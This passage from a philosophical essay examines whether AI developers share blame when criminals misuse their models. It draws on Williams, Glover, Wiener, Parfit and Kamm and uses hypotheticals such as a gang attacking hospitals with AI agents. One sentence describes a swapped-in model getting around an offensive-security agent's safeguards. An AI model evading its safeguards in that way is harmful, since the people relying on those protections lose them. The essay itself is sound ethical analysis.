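But that defence works only if the other people do their job, and Douglas thought that regulators often did not. Ethics committees checked how scientists treated the people they experimented on, but generally didn't ask whether anyone might misuse the results. He also doubted that even a perfect system would excuse scientists completely. In the rare cases where the danger is clear and severe, expecting them to make a quick assessment would burden them very little and might prevent a disaster.

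Douglas concludes that scientists may usually ignore the uses of their work, provided that regulators are doing their part. This is little help to anyone facing a real dual-use problem, because such problems usually arise only where the danger is clear and severe. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, science academies from more than 60 countries endorsed a 2005 statement that "individual good conscience does not justify ignoring the possible misuse" of research.

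Efficiency may even favour giving frontier AI developers more of the work of preventing misuse. A company knows its own model best, and if it runs the model on its own computers, it can see what customers ask for. Regulators would have to get much of their information from the company. Courts usually act after the harm, and can do little about a criminal in a country that won't extradite him. A company that campaigns against regulation has a particularly weak case for leaving misuse to regulators.

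Everybody may also leave the problem to somebody else. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes interviews with 27 AI practitioners, from data labellers to people building finished products. Different organisations did different parts of the work, which made it easy for each to disown what others later did with its part.

### Holding everyone responsible

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, tries to prevent this by starting from the opposite assumption. When a network of people and machines causes harm, he would by default hold everyone who helped cause it fully responsible, whatever they intended, though there can be good reasons to override this default. His approach resembles strict liability in law, which can make a company pay for damage even if it did nothing wrong.

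Floridi designed the scheme for harms that arise from morally neutral acts. For example, farmers who each graze a few animals on common land may together ruin it, though no single farmer did anything wrong. In a case of misuse, however, one person in the network has done something plainly wrong, so the scheme doesn't automatically apply to the hospital attack.

If we apply it anyway, it may conflict less with the misuser-only view than it seems. Floridi cares more about protecting the people affected than about punishing individuals. A company could accept responsibility in his sense by compensating the hospital and improving its own safeguards, and still insist that only the criminal deserves blame.

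The scheme is harder to accept if responsibility does imply blame. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* gives the example of a developer who builds an AI agent for testing network security, using the best safeguards available. A user later replaces the agent's model with a more powerful one, which gets around the safeguards in a way nobody could reasonably have anticipated. The developer helped cause whatever happens next, but blaming them for it seems unfair.

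Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2019), in *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software*, adapt Floridi's scheme so that it doesn't reach everybody. They think that responsibility for what people do with a piece of software sometimes passes back to its developers and sometimes stops before it gets to them, depending on five features:

- how close the software is to the computer's hardware
- how risky it is
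- how sensitive the data is
- how much the developers control or know about the future users
- whether the software has a general or a special purpose

Supplying software close to the hardware, such as the part of an operating system that manages memory, is like supplying paint. The supplier deserves no blame if a customer paints a racist sign. But Wolf and colleagues think a manufacturer could share responsibility if one kind of its spray paint became particularly popular with vandals and it did nothing to discourage them. Risk also matters, since someone who handles material for nuclear weapons has to worry about later uses far more than someone who handles lumber.

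Grodzinsky and colleagues think that three features of AI are reasons to hold its developers responsible: the risk, the developer's choice of training data and the lack of control over users. They count the system's general purpose as a reason not to. For large language models, they conclude that the developers are responsible. They also say that open-source developers' lack of control over users makes them more responsible. Although we usually excuse people for what they can't control, these developers could control whether to release the software in that way.

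Wolf and colleagues give no weights for the five features, so two people could agree about all of them and still disagree about whether the developer is responsible. Grodzinsky and colleagues admit that calling developers either responsible or not may be too simple. They borrow the philosopher Goetze's comparison of developers to parents, who can feel ashamed of what their child did, and answerable for it, without being to blame. Grodzinsky and colleagues accept this comparison for some developers, but not for those who failed to take proper care.

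### A knife, a lock-picking kit and an AI model

Three cases show how far we can apply the view that only the misuser is to blame. In the first, a shop sells a kitchen knife to an ordinary customer, who stabs someone with it. In the second, a dealer sells a lock-picking kit to a man he knows is a burglar. In the third, a company sells access to a general AI model.

| | Kitchen knife | Lock-picking kit for a known burglar | General AI model |
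|---|---|---|---|
| What the seller knows | Very few buyers will hurt anyone | This buyer will probably break into houses | Some users will commit crimes, but not which ones |
| What most buyers want it for | Cooking | Hobby or trade, but not this buyer | Many useful things |
| Worst likely harm | A few deaths | Several burglaries | Possibly a great many deaths |
| What the seller can do after the sale | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Close the account, unless it has published the weights |

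The view that only the misuser is to blame works well in the knife case. The shop had no reason to suspect this customer, and it could hardly stop selling knives to everyone. But the customer's free choice can't be the only reason the shop is blameless. If he had shouted that he was going to kill his brother, his choice would have been just as free, but the shop would have been badly wrong to sell him the knife.

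The burglar's choice is also free, informed and deliberate, so the dealer would be innocent if an intervening agent always took all the blame. Almost nobody would accept that, so defenders of the view must add an exception for sellers who know what a particular buyer is going to do. The exception is reasonable, and most AI companies would gladly accept it, because they rarely know what a new customer is going to do.

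An AI company can know that some of its users will misuse its model without knowing which ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dealer sells 1,000 lock-picking kits a year and knows that ten of the buyers will be burglars, but not which ten. He isn't as bad as a dealer who sells to someone he knows is a burglar. But suppose a cheap identity check would put off eight of the ten. If he skips it, he shares the blame for those eight burglars' crimes. If he does the check and two burglars still get through, he has a much stronger case that only they are to blame.

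Unlike this dealer, an AI company that runs its own model can keep checking on customers after the sale. If its monitoring shows that a customer is planning an attack and the company leaves the account open, it is like a dealer who knows his customer is a burglar. Choosing not to look doesn't excuse the company either. Krook notes that a hired helper who suspects a crime and avoids asking questions may still have the guilty knowledge that the law requires. A company that publishes the model's weights is more like someone who leaves lock-picking kits in the street, because it can't monitor who takes them or how they are used.

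The dealer who checks his customers can accept that two of them turn out to be burglars, because the harm they do is limited. If the two were terrorists, and the kit would help them make a biological weapon, careful checks would not be enough to justify selling it. The terrorists would be guilty of mass murder, but the dealer would also have been wrong to sell the kits at all.

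## Virtue ethics: integrity and self-deception

A chemist might accept that taking a weapons job would leave nobody worse off, and that the people who used the weapons would be the guilty ones, and still feel that he couldn't do the work and live with himself. A consequentialist is likely to treat this feeling as a harm to the chemist, to be weighed against his salary. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought this was a misunderstanding of the feeling. He explained why with two stories in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), in which he argued against the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. Utilitarians are consequentialists who judge results by how much happiness they contain.

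Williams's argument is about how people's actions express who they are, which virtue ethicists also care about. But he was not an orthodox virtue ethicist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he thought our ethical life was too untidy for any systematic theory.

### George and Jim

George has just finished his doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him decently paid work in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but points out that the laboratory won't go away if George refuses. He also knows that the job would otherwise go to a man without scruples who would probably push the research along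 faster, which is partly why he wants George to have it.

George is in much the same position as Glover's scientist, except that the person who would take the job instead of him is worse. He can therefore also use the careful developer's argument, since his taking the job would probably slow the research down.

Jim is on a botanical expedition when he wanders into a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives to discourage protests against the government. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If he does, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim has no chance of overpowering the soldiers, and the captives are begging him to accept.

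Williams thought a utilitarian had to say that George should obviously take the job and Jim should obviously shoot. He thought this was wrong about George but probably right about Jim. He still objected to how quickly utilitarians reach their answer about Jim. They only compare one death with twenty, without considering that each of us might be specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do.

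Williams also objected to how utilitarians treat a person's deepest commitments. Most of what we want can reasonably give way to other people's needs, but people also have commitments that their lives are about, such as a cause, a career or another person. George's opposition to chemical weapons may be one of these. The utilitarian counts the satisfaction George would get from sticking to it, adds everyone else's satisfactions, and tells him to drop it if the total favours the job. Williams thought this was absurd, because George's decisions come from his convictions, and treating them as one more input cuts him off from his own actions. This is what he meant by calling utilitarianism an attack on integrity.

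The utilitarian case for George taking a job he hates depends largely on his rival's zeal. Under utilitarianism, other people's bad projects therefore determine what George should do with his life. The careful developer's argument likewise gives everyone else a stronger reason to build the more reckless the worst company is. Williams remarked that the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative". An AI company that says its rivals leave it no choice is also wrong, since it could stop and accept the consequences.

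A utilitarian may reply that by refusing, Jim would put his own squeamishness ahead of nineteen lives. Williams admitted that this is unsettling to hear, but thought it assumed what it was meant to prove. Jim's horror expresses his belief that shooting the man would be wrong, and isn't merely an unpleasant experience he wants to avoid. Once he regards it as merely unpleasant, he has already become a utilitarian, and his horror then counts for almost nothing.

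Williams went further and argued that a consistent utilitarian shouldn't count such feelings at all. If taking the job is right on other grounds, George's guilt is irrational. Counting irrational distress might also justify, for example, removing a harmless minority because a prejudiced majority can't bear the sight of them.

This is awkward for Glover, who gave the weapons scientist's self-disgust as a reason to refuse. Glover can still count the harm of losing self-respect as a reason to refuse, whether or not the guilt is rational. But George's conscience then matters only as a threat to his future behaviour, which is the attitude Williams criticized.

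AI developers are closer to George than to Jim. Williams suggested that it may matter whether the people at risk are present, or are hypothetical, in the future or elsewhere. Jim can see the captives and hear what they want, but nobody can identify the people a criminal will hurt with a model that doesn't exist yet, or those who would suffer if a rival built it instead. Williams also warned that examples like these leave out how the person got into the situation. Jim arrived by accident, whereas a leading AI company that says it can't leave the race has usually helped to create it.

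But the argument from integrity applies only to commitments that someone already has. An engineer who has never worried about misuse doesn't betray her commitments by building a frontier model. If she has spent her life trying to cure a disease and thinks AI will cure it, she might betray them by refusing. Williams gives people like George a good reason to refuse, but he doesn't show that building is wrong for everyone.

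### The Solzhenitsyn principle

Glover replied to Williams in the paper that introduced the weapons scientist. He named Williams's outlook the Solzhenitsyn principle, after a line that the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn quoted from one of his own characters in his *Nobel Lecture* (1972). The line is roughly that a lie may come into the world, and may even rule it, but not through me.

As Glover pointed out, someone who holds this principle can judge results to be bad in the ordinary way and add that they won't be the one who brings them about. They needn't think that any act is wrong regardless of its results. They disagree with a strict consequentialist only when the total results favour taking part.

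Glover objected that in those cases other people probably suffer because we keep our hands clean. If George refuses and the zealous rival develops a deadlier weapon, George keeps his self-respect but strangers may die. Glover thought giving one's own purity so much weight was a kind of self-indulgence.

He also doubted that people lose their integrity when they overrule a moral feeling. Someone might feel revulsion at animal experiments, then consider what medicine gains from them and decide that the revulsion was excessive. They are still the same person, and have only noticed that their moral feelings conflict. Moral feelings can also be hard to tell apart from other kinds. Glover's atheist, in bed on a Sunday morning, may feel guilt exactly like a believer's, and he is right to ignore it.

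These points show that we shouldn't trust every pang of conscience, but they don't fully answer Williams. He was writing about convictions that people have built their lives around, and George's view of chemical weapons may have survived years of thought. An AI researcher who feels uneasy on her first day at a frontier company should probably examine the feeling before acting on it. If she has examined it for five years and still thinks the work is wrong, Glover's example isn't a reason for her to overrule it.

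Glover illustrated the danger of being possessive about one's own virtue with a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman dies and ends up in a lake of fire. God hears that she did one good deed, giving a beggar an onion from her garden, and tells her guardian angel to hold out the onion to her. The angel has nearly pulled her out when other sinners grab her to escape too. She kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, not theirs. The onion breaks and she falls back into the lake.

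The story is unfair to George if he refuses because he is thinking about the people the weapons would kill. It fits someone who refuses for the sake of having refused. Glover imagined two explanations Jim might give for refusing to shoot. If Jim said he simply couldn't bring himself to do it, Glover would see an admirable trait that had too much power over him. If Jim said he had read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and wanted to preserve his integrity, even if nineteen more people died as a result, he would be like the old woman.

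Glover thought the principle attracts us partly because we admire the people who live by it. Solzhenitsyn defied the Soviet government at great personal risk, and a more calculating man might not have. But we admire people who act on many different moral views, and we can't follow them all at once. Honesty, loyalty and a horror of killing are excellent traits, and a consequentialist has good reason to encourage them, but they sometimes lead good people to bad decisions. Glover also observed that Solzhenitsyn's example had effects in Russia that were well worth the risk, even if nobody could measure them. His stand may therefore have been right by consequentialist standards too.

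This distinction also applies to AI companies. If an admirable person can be wrong to refuse to build frontier AI, they can also be wrong to build it, so the sincerity and kindness of a company's staff aren't good evidence that its strategy is right.

### Norbert Wiener's two answers

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener faced the question in practice. According to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*, he had developed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War. After the war, a scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper he had written for the government. Wiener refused, and in January 1947 he made his refusal public in a letter to the *Atlantic Monthly*.

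In his letter *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), Norbert Wiener wrote that since Hiroshima and Nagasaki nobody could assume that providing scientific information was innocent. He thought the only practical use of guided missiles was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. But he admitted that the company could get the paper without him, because it belonged to a government organisation and anyone who tried hard enough would find it. He could therefore protest only "pro forma".

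Wiener was glad that the paper was hard to obtain, because the request for it let him raise the moral question. He drew other scientists' attention to the letter so that they could make their own decisions in similar situations. He also said he didn't expect to publish any future work that militarists might use to do damage. This probably mattered more than withholding the old paper, since nobody could look up results he hadn't published.

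In April, Fenwick (1947) commented on the letter in *Pure Science*, an article in the Trotskyist newspaper *Labor Action*. He called the refusal honourable, especially when most scientists seemed content to enjoy public esteem and higher salaries. But like Glover, he admired Wiener without being convinced by the decision. He thought it was of limited use, and that critics with lower moral standards than Wiener's had successfully attacked his logic.

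In the same year, Wiener used the replaceability argument himself. He was finishing a book about cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He expected the field to produce automatic factories and make much ordinary mental work worthless. In a passage from the book, *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), he wrote that scientists could not suppress the new techniques, and that trying to would only leave the techniques to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers".

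Wiener took different positions on guided missiles and cybernetics because he could see no good use for the missiles but thought cybernetics had unbounded possibilities for both good and evil. A frontier model is more like cybernetics, so his letter isn't a simple precedent for refusing to build one.

His advice about cybernetics doesn't offer AI companies much support either. He thought scientists should make sure the public understood what was coming, and should limit their own work to fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology and psychology. He had already tried to warn American union leaders about automation. They were sympathetic, but he found the labour movement unprepared for such large questions. Today, a researcher who followed his advice might work on specialised medical systems, but she would hardly try to build the most capable general model before a rival did.

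Wiener also didn't use the argument to reassure himself. Some people hoped that the new field's benefits would outweigh its contribution to the concentration of power, and he called this "a very slight hope". Someone looking for an excuse would probably have chosen a more comfortable conclusion.

### Could a good person build it?

Integrity alone doesn't make someone good, because a cruel person can be faithful to cruel commitments. Virtue ethicists would also ask whether a developer is brave, just, honest and compassionate, and whether they have the judgment to see what these qualities require in a particular situation.

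Compassion can be a reason to build. Someone who, like Amodei, lost a parent to a disease that later became curable isn't making excuses if they want to spare other families the same loss. A sense of responsibility can also keep people in a bad organisation. A good nurse may stay at a badly run hospital because the patients are safer with her there, and we would think less of her if she left only to avoid association with it.

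A safety researcher at an AI company may see herself the same way. But the nurse doesn't help make people ill, whereas the researcher's work may help her company sell a more powerful model.

The older chemist in Williams's story is a closer comparison. He dislikes the weapons, but he has influence and uses it to keep a zealous man out of the laboratory. He may be doing the most decent thing he can. If so, we would expect him to have objected to particular projects and to be able to say what he would refuse to do. If all he has done in ten years is recruit other people with doubts, George should be suspicious.

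Courage doesn't clearly favour building or refusing. Williams mentions a Socratic idea that courage is especially connected with keeping a clear sense of what one regards as most important. An engineer may need courage to turn down a large salary, and a safety researcher may need it to tell her managers that a model isn't ready, but someone who stays and says nothing shows little of it.

Humility is more of a problem for the careful company, because its case usually depends on being safer than whoever would replace it. Williams was suspicious of humility, and thought that anything beyond correct self-appraisal was, in a secular setting, only subservience to other people. But such a company needs correct self-appraisal, because its rivals may also think they are the careful ones, and they can't all be right. A humble company would therefore let outsiders check whether its safeguards are better,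 and would take the answer seriously if they were not.

People know to look for greed, but pride in being the responsible one is harder to notice because it feels like conscience. A company with this pride may come to depend on having reckless rivals, since it has no special role without them. It may be quick to believe bad news about its rivals' safety tests and slow to believe good news. People who refuse to build frontier AI can be proud in a similar way. A researcher who has left the industry may be so attached to her clean record that she won't advise a former colleague on how to make a model safer, much like the woman in Dostoevsky's story of the onion, who kicks away the people trying to be saved with her.

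### Finding reasons afterwards

Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, which is skill at finding the means to any goal, good or bad. Clever people are also good at finding reasons for what they already want to do, and the replaceability argument is convenient because it lets them keep the job, the salary and a good opinion of themselves. It relies on a guess about what somebody else would have done, which is hard to check. Hinton said that he consoled himself with the argument, which suggests that he used it for comfort rather than as evidence.

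Self-deception needn't involve believing anything false. Suppose an engineer receives a generous offer from an AI company. She spends the weekend reading about the poor safety record of its main rival, and no time on whether her company's releases make that rival hurry. Everything she read may be true, but she would have looked much harder for problems if the same evidence had been a reason to turn down the money.

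The careful version of the argument makes self-deception particularly easy, because it turns a tempting job into a duty. A person who says "I may as well take the money, since somebody will" probably knows that this sounds self-serving. If she says "I have to do this, because the others are worse", she can feel that she is making a sacrifice, even if she has wanted the job for years.

These motives don't make the argument false, and people can also deceive themselves about why they refuse. Someone who fears that they aren't good enough for a leading laboratory, or whose friends despise AI companies, may convince themselves that they are not applying out of principle.

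Motives are hard to see, so it is better to look at how people use the argument. One sign of honesty is that they accept it from others. If a careful company thinks its rivals' behaviour justifies its own early release, it should accept the same justification from a rival, but most companies would probably call that an excuse. Another sign is that they have said in advance what would change their minds. Carlsmith's plan to arrange his finances so that he can leave Anthropic counts in his favour. Amodei's promise to stop if AI could not be built safely is weaker evidence, because Anthropic would judge whether that condition had been met.

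It is also reassuring if the argument sometimes requires them to give something up. Wiener believed that other people would develop cybernetics whatever he did, but he still thought he should keep his own work away from its military and most profitable uses.

### How AI developers see themselves

The 2025 *AI and Society* article *Excuses, excuses* asks whether developers' jobs can excuse them from moral responsibility. It argues that the AI industry depends on developers but marginalises them as moral agents. Developers can fail to think about their own responsibilities while their employers ask them to build "thinking machines". The article aims to show that this is morally unjustifiable.

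It combines philosophy with existing studies in which researchers asked developers about their moral agency. To work out what a good AI developer would be, it draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre and on Arthur Applbaum's work on adversary roles, such as a lawyer who must fight for one side. It then compares what developers said with the excuses that Dennis Thompson and Helen Nissenbaum associate with the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning blame when many people contribute to a result.

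*Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency* (MacIntyre, 1999) helps to explain why a conscientious employee might not notice a moral problem. It describes an imaginary man called J, who could be anybody, in a society where roles were unusually well defined and everybody knew what to expect of everybody else. Someone in J's position could meet all these expectations without ever asking what his work was for. An AI engineer whose role is to make a model respond faster might do that job perfectly and never wonder who was using the model. Williams thought it was bad faith to suppose that a person's roles fully describe their responsibilities.

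According to the article, however, developers in the studies do see themselves as responsible for more than their role. They lack a strong community that could examine their choices, and their workplaces often make it hard to act on their moral views. If this is right, self-deception can't be the whole explanation, because some developers know they face a moral question and have nobody to discuss it with.

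Tricia Griffin, the article's lead author, interviewed more than 40 developers for her doctorate. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, she says it suits companies to treat developers as "code monkeys", replaceable workers who don't ask ethical questions that might reduce profits. An engineer who says that somebody else would have done the work may therefore be repeating her employer's opinion of her. Griffin also says that developers at conferences check each other's models for technical faults, but that ethics brings no prestige. A developer can more easily believe a weak excuse if the peers she respects won't question it.

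This evidence is limited because the article relies on what developers told researchers, and a developer who was deceiving himself would also say he took his responsibilities seriously. Griffin's examples are also mostly not about misuse. In one, a Dutch algorithm rated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to commit benefit fraud. The system itself treated people unjustly in that case, and developers may feel much less responsible when a stranger uses their system to commit a crime. A stronger community might not help either, because people in the same industry could approve each other's excuses.

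More virtuous developers may also not be enough. The essayist Dominic Burbidge described programming as a practice that has its own moral ends and requires moral habits. Pope Leo XIV similarly urged people who build AI to cultivate moral discernment. The New Atlantis' *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics*, a reply to Burbidge, agrees that AI ethics needs to begin with the people who write the code, but objects that making them moral is not enough. This objection is especially strong for misuse, because a criminal is no less dangerous when honest and brave people built his tools. Their character helps his victims only if it leads them to act, such as by noticing the danger early or refusing to approve a release.

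## Does a willing substitute excuse the developer?

A developer might not be excused at all by the fact that a rival would build the same model if it refused. This may be true even if the rival were certain to release the model on the same day, with the same safeguards, and the same criminals would use it against the same people. How often this would happen is a matter of evidence.

### The guard at Auschwitz

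Most people reject the excuse once they see that it would also cover Glover's hired killer and his overseer at Belsen, but the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer accepts that conclusion. *What Charity Without God Looks Like* (Cook, 2015), a hostile review of Singer's book *The Most Good You Can Do*, quotes him saying that, for someone who judges actions by their consequences, a person is complicit in a harm only if they affect how likely it is. Singer concedes that on this view some guards at Auschwitz "were not acting wrongly", because refusing would only have led to their replacement, perhaps by someone more brutal.

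When the book came out, Oskar Gröning, a 93-year-old former SS man, was on trial in Germany as an accessory to murder. At Auschwitz he had counted the money of people who died in the gas chambers. According to The Conversation's *Oskar Groening and our own guilt for crimes committed collectively*, the killing sickened him, and he applied for a transfer although he knew it would take him to a combat zone. Somebody else would have counted the money if he hadn't. He still said he was morally guilty, but on Singer's view he was probably mistaken.

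Gröning's feelings don't prove his guilt. We usually call people complicit in a crime only if they share its aim, and Gröning didn't. As The Conversation points out, if he is guilty anyway, so are many people who work for organisations whose injustices they disapprove of. That could include an engineer whose company sells AI to a murderous government.

An AI developer will say that it is nothing like a camp guard or a hired killer, because it doesn't want anyone to die, most of its customers do useful things with its model, and nobody gets hurt unless a criminal decides to hurt them. These differences may be real, and they may be enough to justify building the model. But the hired killer has a willing substitute too. If he is guilty and the developer is innocent, these differences must be the reason, and the developer should defend itself with them rather than with the substitute.

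The developer also can't claim credit if the substitute would have built the same thing. Hans Globke was a German official who worked on the Nazis' racial laws. According to *The private conscience and legitimate authority*, his defenders said people should thank Globke because a more enthusiastic man would otherwise have had the post. Even if Globke did keep out someone worse, a developer can't say the same if the substitute would have been just as careful.

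### Two assassins

There are two ways someone can do a harmful thing and make no difference to the outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), two assassins take aim at a dictator, having agreed that one of them will shoot. One fires and kills him. The other sees the trigger pulled and holds fire, but would have fired if the first hadn't. This is called pre-emption. If both had fired and their bullets had struck at the same time, each enough to kill, it would have been simultaneous overdetermination.

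A company that would build the model only if this developer refused is a backup, like the man who would have shot the dictator if his partner hadn't. In such cases it is usually clear who caused the harm. The woman killed the dictator, although he would have died anyway. The philosopher David Lewis explained this by breaking the story into steps. Once her bullet was in the air, the man had already decided not to shoot, so the death depended on that bullet, and the bullet depended on her taking aim. No such chain leads from the man to the death. Similarly, once a developer has released its model and the rival has dropped its plans, a criminal who needs such a model depends on the developer's. The criminal's free choice may still break the chain between the developer and the harm, but the rival's willingness to build one doesn't.

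Lewis thought people had no clear judgments about cases of simultaneous overdetermination, in which several causes occur together and each would have been enough alone. He therefore considered them a poor test for theories of causation. Such cases are harder to avoid in the ethics of AI, because several companies usually sell similar models at the same time.

Two people can each affect exactly how a harm happens in a way that hardly matters to the victim. Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, discuss two vandals whose rocks hit a window together. The glass would have shattered slightly differently if only one rock had hit it, and one might deny on such grounds that overdetermination ever really happens. In a draft paper, *What We Together Do* (1988), Derek Parfit argued that killing is wrong only if it shortens the victim's life. If two men shoot someone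 at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither man has shortened his life.

### Three developers and ninety patients

A gang attacks a group of hospitals with three AI agents, each from a different company. Any one of them could have shut the hospitals down by itself. All three succeed at the same moment, and ninety patients are seriously injured.

Without company A's agent, there would still have been 90 injuries, so A made no difference to the total. The same is true of B and C. But if none of the three had supplied an agent, nobody would have been hurt, so together they made a difference of 90 injuries. If we hold each company responsible only for the difference it made on its own, none of them is responsible for any of the injuries.

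Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) describes this as a case in which consequentialism seems to fail by its own standards. The act seems wrong because the results are bad when enough people do it, yet consequentialism gives no grounds for condemning any one person who does it. Kagan answers that people usually don't know whether they will make the difference. If a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, most purchases change nothing, but any purchase might be the one that triggers the next order. A one in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths is as bad, on average, as causing one. Barry and Øverland object that this doesn't help when people know that the harm will happen regardless, as these companies do.

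Another answer is to divide the harm equally, so that each company is responsible for 30 injuries. Narveson (2002), in *Collective Responsibility*, argues for assigning responsibility in proportion to each individual's contribution. Equal division at least accounts for all the injuries. But if the gang had used six more companies' agents, each share would have fallen to 10, though A, B and C would have behaved no better. Parfit objected that there is no fixed quantity of blame to share out, since two murderers don't each deserve half the blame that one would.

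Equal shares also don't show how many deaths each company could have prevented. If each agent could do only one stage of the attack, the gang would have needed all three, and any one company could have saved all ninety patients by refusing. Its share would still be 30. An online essay, *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), gives an example in which two people save two lives together and neither could have saved anyone alone. Each should count two lives, not one, when deciding whether to help.

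Glover's principle of divisibility, which made each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm, doesn't justify dividing responsibility equally here. Glover meant it for harms that increase by degrees, such as hunger or a power cut that lasts a little longer with every heater left on. He thought cases with a sharp threshold were different, such as an election, where a vote that doesn't decide the result makes no difference to who wins. In this example, one agent is enough to cross the threshold and the others add nothing to the harm.

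Or we could hold each company responsible for all 90. The total is then 270, which is a problem only if responsibility has to add up to the harm. An injured patient's complaint against A doesn't become a third as strong when she learns that B and C also supplied the gang. But full responsibility is a poor guide to what A should have done, because it suggests that A could have saved 90 people by refusing, when it could have saved nobody.

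| How we assign the 90 injuries | Any one agent was enough | The gang needed all three agents |
|---|---|---|
| By the difference each company made | 0 each | 90 each |
| In equal shares | 30 each | 30 each |
| Full responsibility for each | 90 each | 90 each |

Only the difference test distinguishes the two situations, so it is hard to give up, even though it excuses everyone in one of them.

### Wrong as a group

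Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, tried to keep the difference test without excusing everybody. He rejected equal shares and thought we should normally ask what difference an act makes. But he added that an act which makes no difference can still be wrong if it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. A, B and C together harmed ninety patients, so in his view each acted wrongly. Unlike Kutz's account of complicity, this doesn't require them to have shared a goal.

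This approach requires us to say which acts belong to the set. Suppose that company D sold the gang a program for designing logos. If all four companies had refused, the patients would have been safe, so we might say that the four together made the difference, even though D was irrelevant. The usual solution, which *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* (2018) attributes to Parfit and more recently to Neil Feit, is to count only the smallest set that made the difference, which excludes D. But there may be more than one smallest set. Suppose the gang had needed any two of the three agents. The patients would then have been safe if A and B had refused, or B and C, or A and C. This complicates the solution but doesn't defeat it, since A, B and C each belong to two of the sets.

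Parfit's solution works much worse for a willing substitute. Suppose that only one developer releases a model, while its rival is ready to release one instead but never builds it. The victims would have been safe only if both had been unwilling, so the smallest set must include the rival. But it seems absurd to say that a company harmed people with a model it never built. (The assassin who held his fire is different, because he had joined the plot and taken aim.) If we leave the rival out, the set contains only the developer, whose release made no difference on its own, so Parfit's solution no longer explains why the developer acted wrongly.

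It is also unclear why belonging to the set should give anyone a reason to act differently. If A knows that B and C will supply the gang anyway, its refusal only reduces the number of culprits from three to two. Four years later, in *What We Together Do*, Parfit gave up the idea, writing that "the mistake was mine". He now thought that people who overdetermine a harm may act wrongly together even if none of them acts wrongly individually, much as people who are each weak may be strong together. But he held that only individuals make decisions and deserve blame, so this verdict on the group doesn't help A decide what to do. He also asked why it should matter whether the rest of a harm comes from other people or from nature. If lightning, rather than B and C, had been about to shut down the hospitals, A wouldn't have belonged to any group, but supplying the gang would surely have been just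 as bad.

Parfit thought blame depends on what people intend and believe, and that the actual effects of their acts are partly a matter of luck. He considered three versions of the double shooting. If neither gunman knew about the other, each was attempting murder and was as guilty as if he had acted alone. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would, so even a consequentialist can say the agreement was wrong. If they made no agreement but each was certain the other would shoot, we have to ask why they shot.

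A company that would have built its model even with no rivals isn't less to blame because it happened to have some. The developer's earlier actions may also be part of the reason a substitute is certain. If two companies each announce, without any agreement between them, that they will release a model whatever the other does, each gives the other an excuse to claim later that holding back is useless.

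*Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects Parfit's original view, and argues that in these cases a person's intentions help determine whether the act itself is permissible. That standard would be lenient to most AI companies, since they intend none of the injuries.

### A weaker reason, but still a reason

Barry and Øverland look for a reason that doesn't depend on intentions or groups. In their example, fifty-one people shovel waste from their gardens into a lake, and the water rises and drowns Robinson, who lives on an island there. Forty loads would have been enough to drown him. They think each person's reason not to shovel depends on how bad the outcome is and on the chance of being among those whose waste actually drowns Robinson. Here that chance is 40 in 51, or about 78%. If one load were enough, it would be 1 in 51.

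On this account, it matters whether the other companies are already selling or merely willing to. If the gang picks one of three equally good agents at random, company A has a one in three chance of being the supplier. If A is the only company selling such an agent and B and C are waiting to replace it, A will certainly be the supplier. So competitors already in the market weaken A's reason to hold back in this respect, but companies that would only step in if A withdrew don't.

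Barry and Øverland do think the reason is weaker in another way, because Robinson will drown whatever any one person does. Someone may shovel waste into the lake to save another person's life, which wouldn't be permissible if Robinson would otherwise have lived. But he shouldn't do it just to help a friend tidy her garden. Their argument is about people who do harm, and a developer who only enables it presumably has an even weaker reason.

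This seems about right, but it helps the developer less than one might expect, because the substitute would have provided the cures and other benefits too. The decision to build adds only the developer's own gains, such as profit and prestige, and any side effects. These may be closer in importance to tidying a garden than to saving a life.

Budolfson argues that existing deontological theories, like consequentialist ones, can't plausibly explain what individuals ought to do when their choices make no difference. He proposes a new kind of reason, whose strength depends on how essential harm is to the act. On this view, Glover's scientist has a much stronger reason to refuse than an AI developer does, because harm is essential to a weapon but not to a general-purpose model.

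### Helping with an evil that would happen anyway

In "Responsibility and Collaboration" (1999), later a chapter of her book *Intricate Ethics*, the philosopher Frances Kamm argued that someone who helps a wrongdoer may sometimes bear none of the responsibility. She starts with Williams's story of Jim, who can save nineteen captives by shooting one. The captive he shoots would have died anyway, but Kamm is more interested in the fact that the captain holding the captives proposed the shooting.

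To test this, Kamm imagines that the captain makes no offer. Jim, watching from a distance, learns from an infallible brain scanner that the captain would release nineteen captives if somebody shot one. So Jim shoots one. Kamm thinks that some of the responsibility stays with Jim in this case, but that all of it passes to the captain if Jim shoots in response to an offer. Similarly, she thinks that when a lawyer evicts a poor tenant as a landlord's agent, the landlord is to blame and the lawyer is not.

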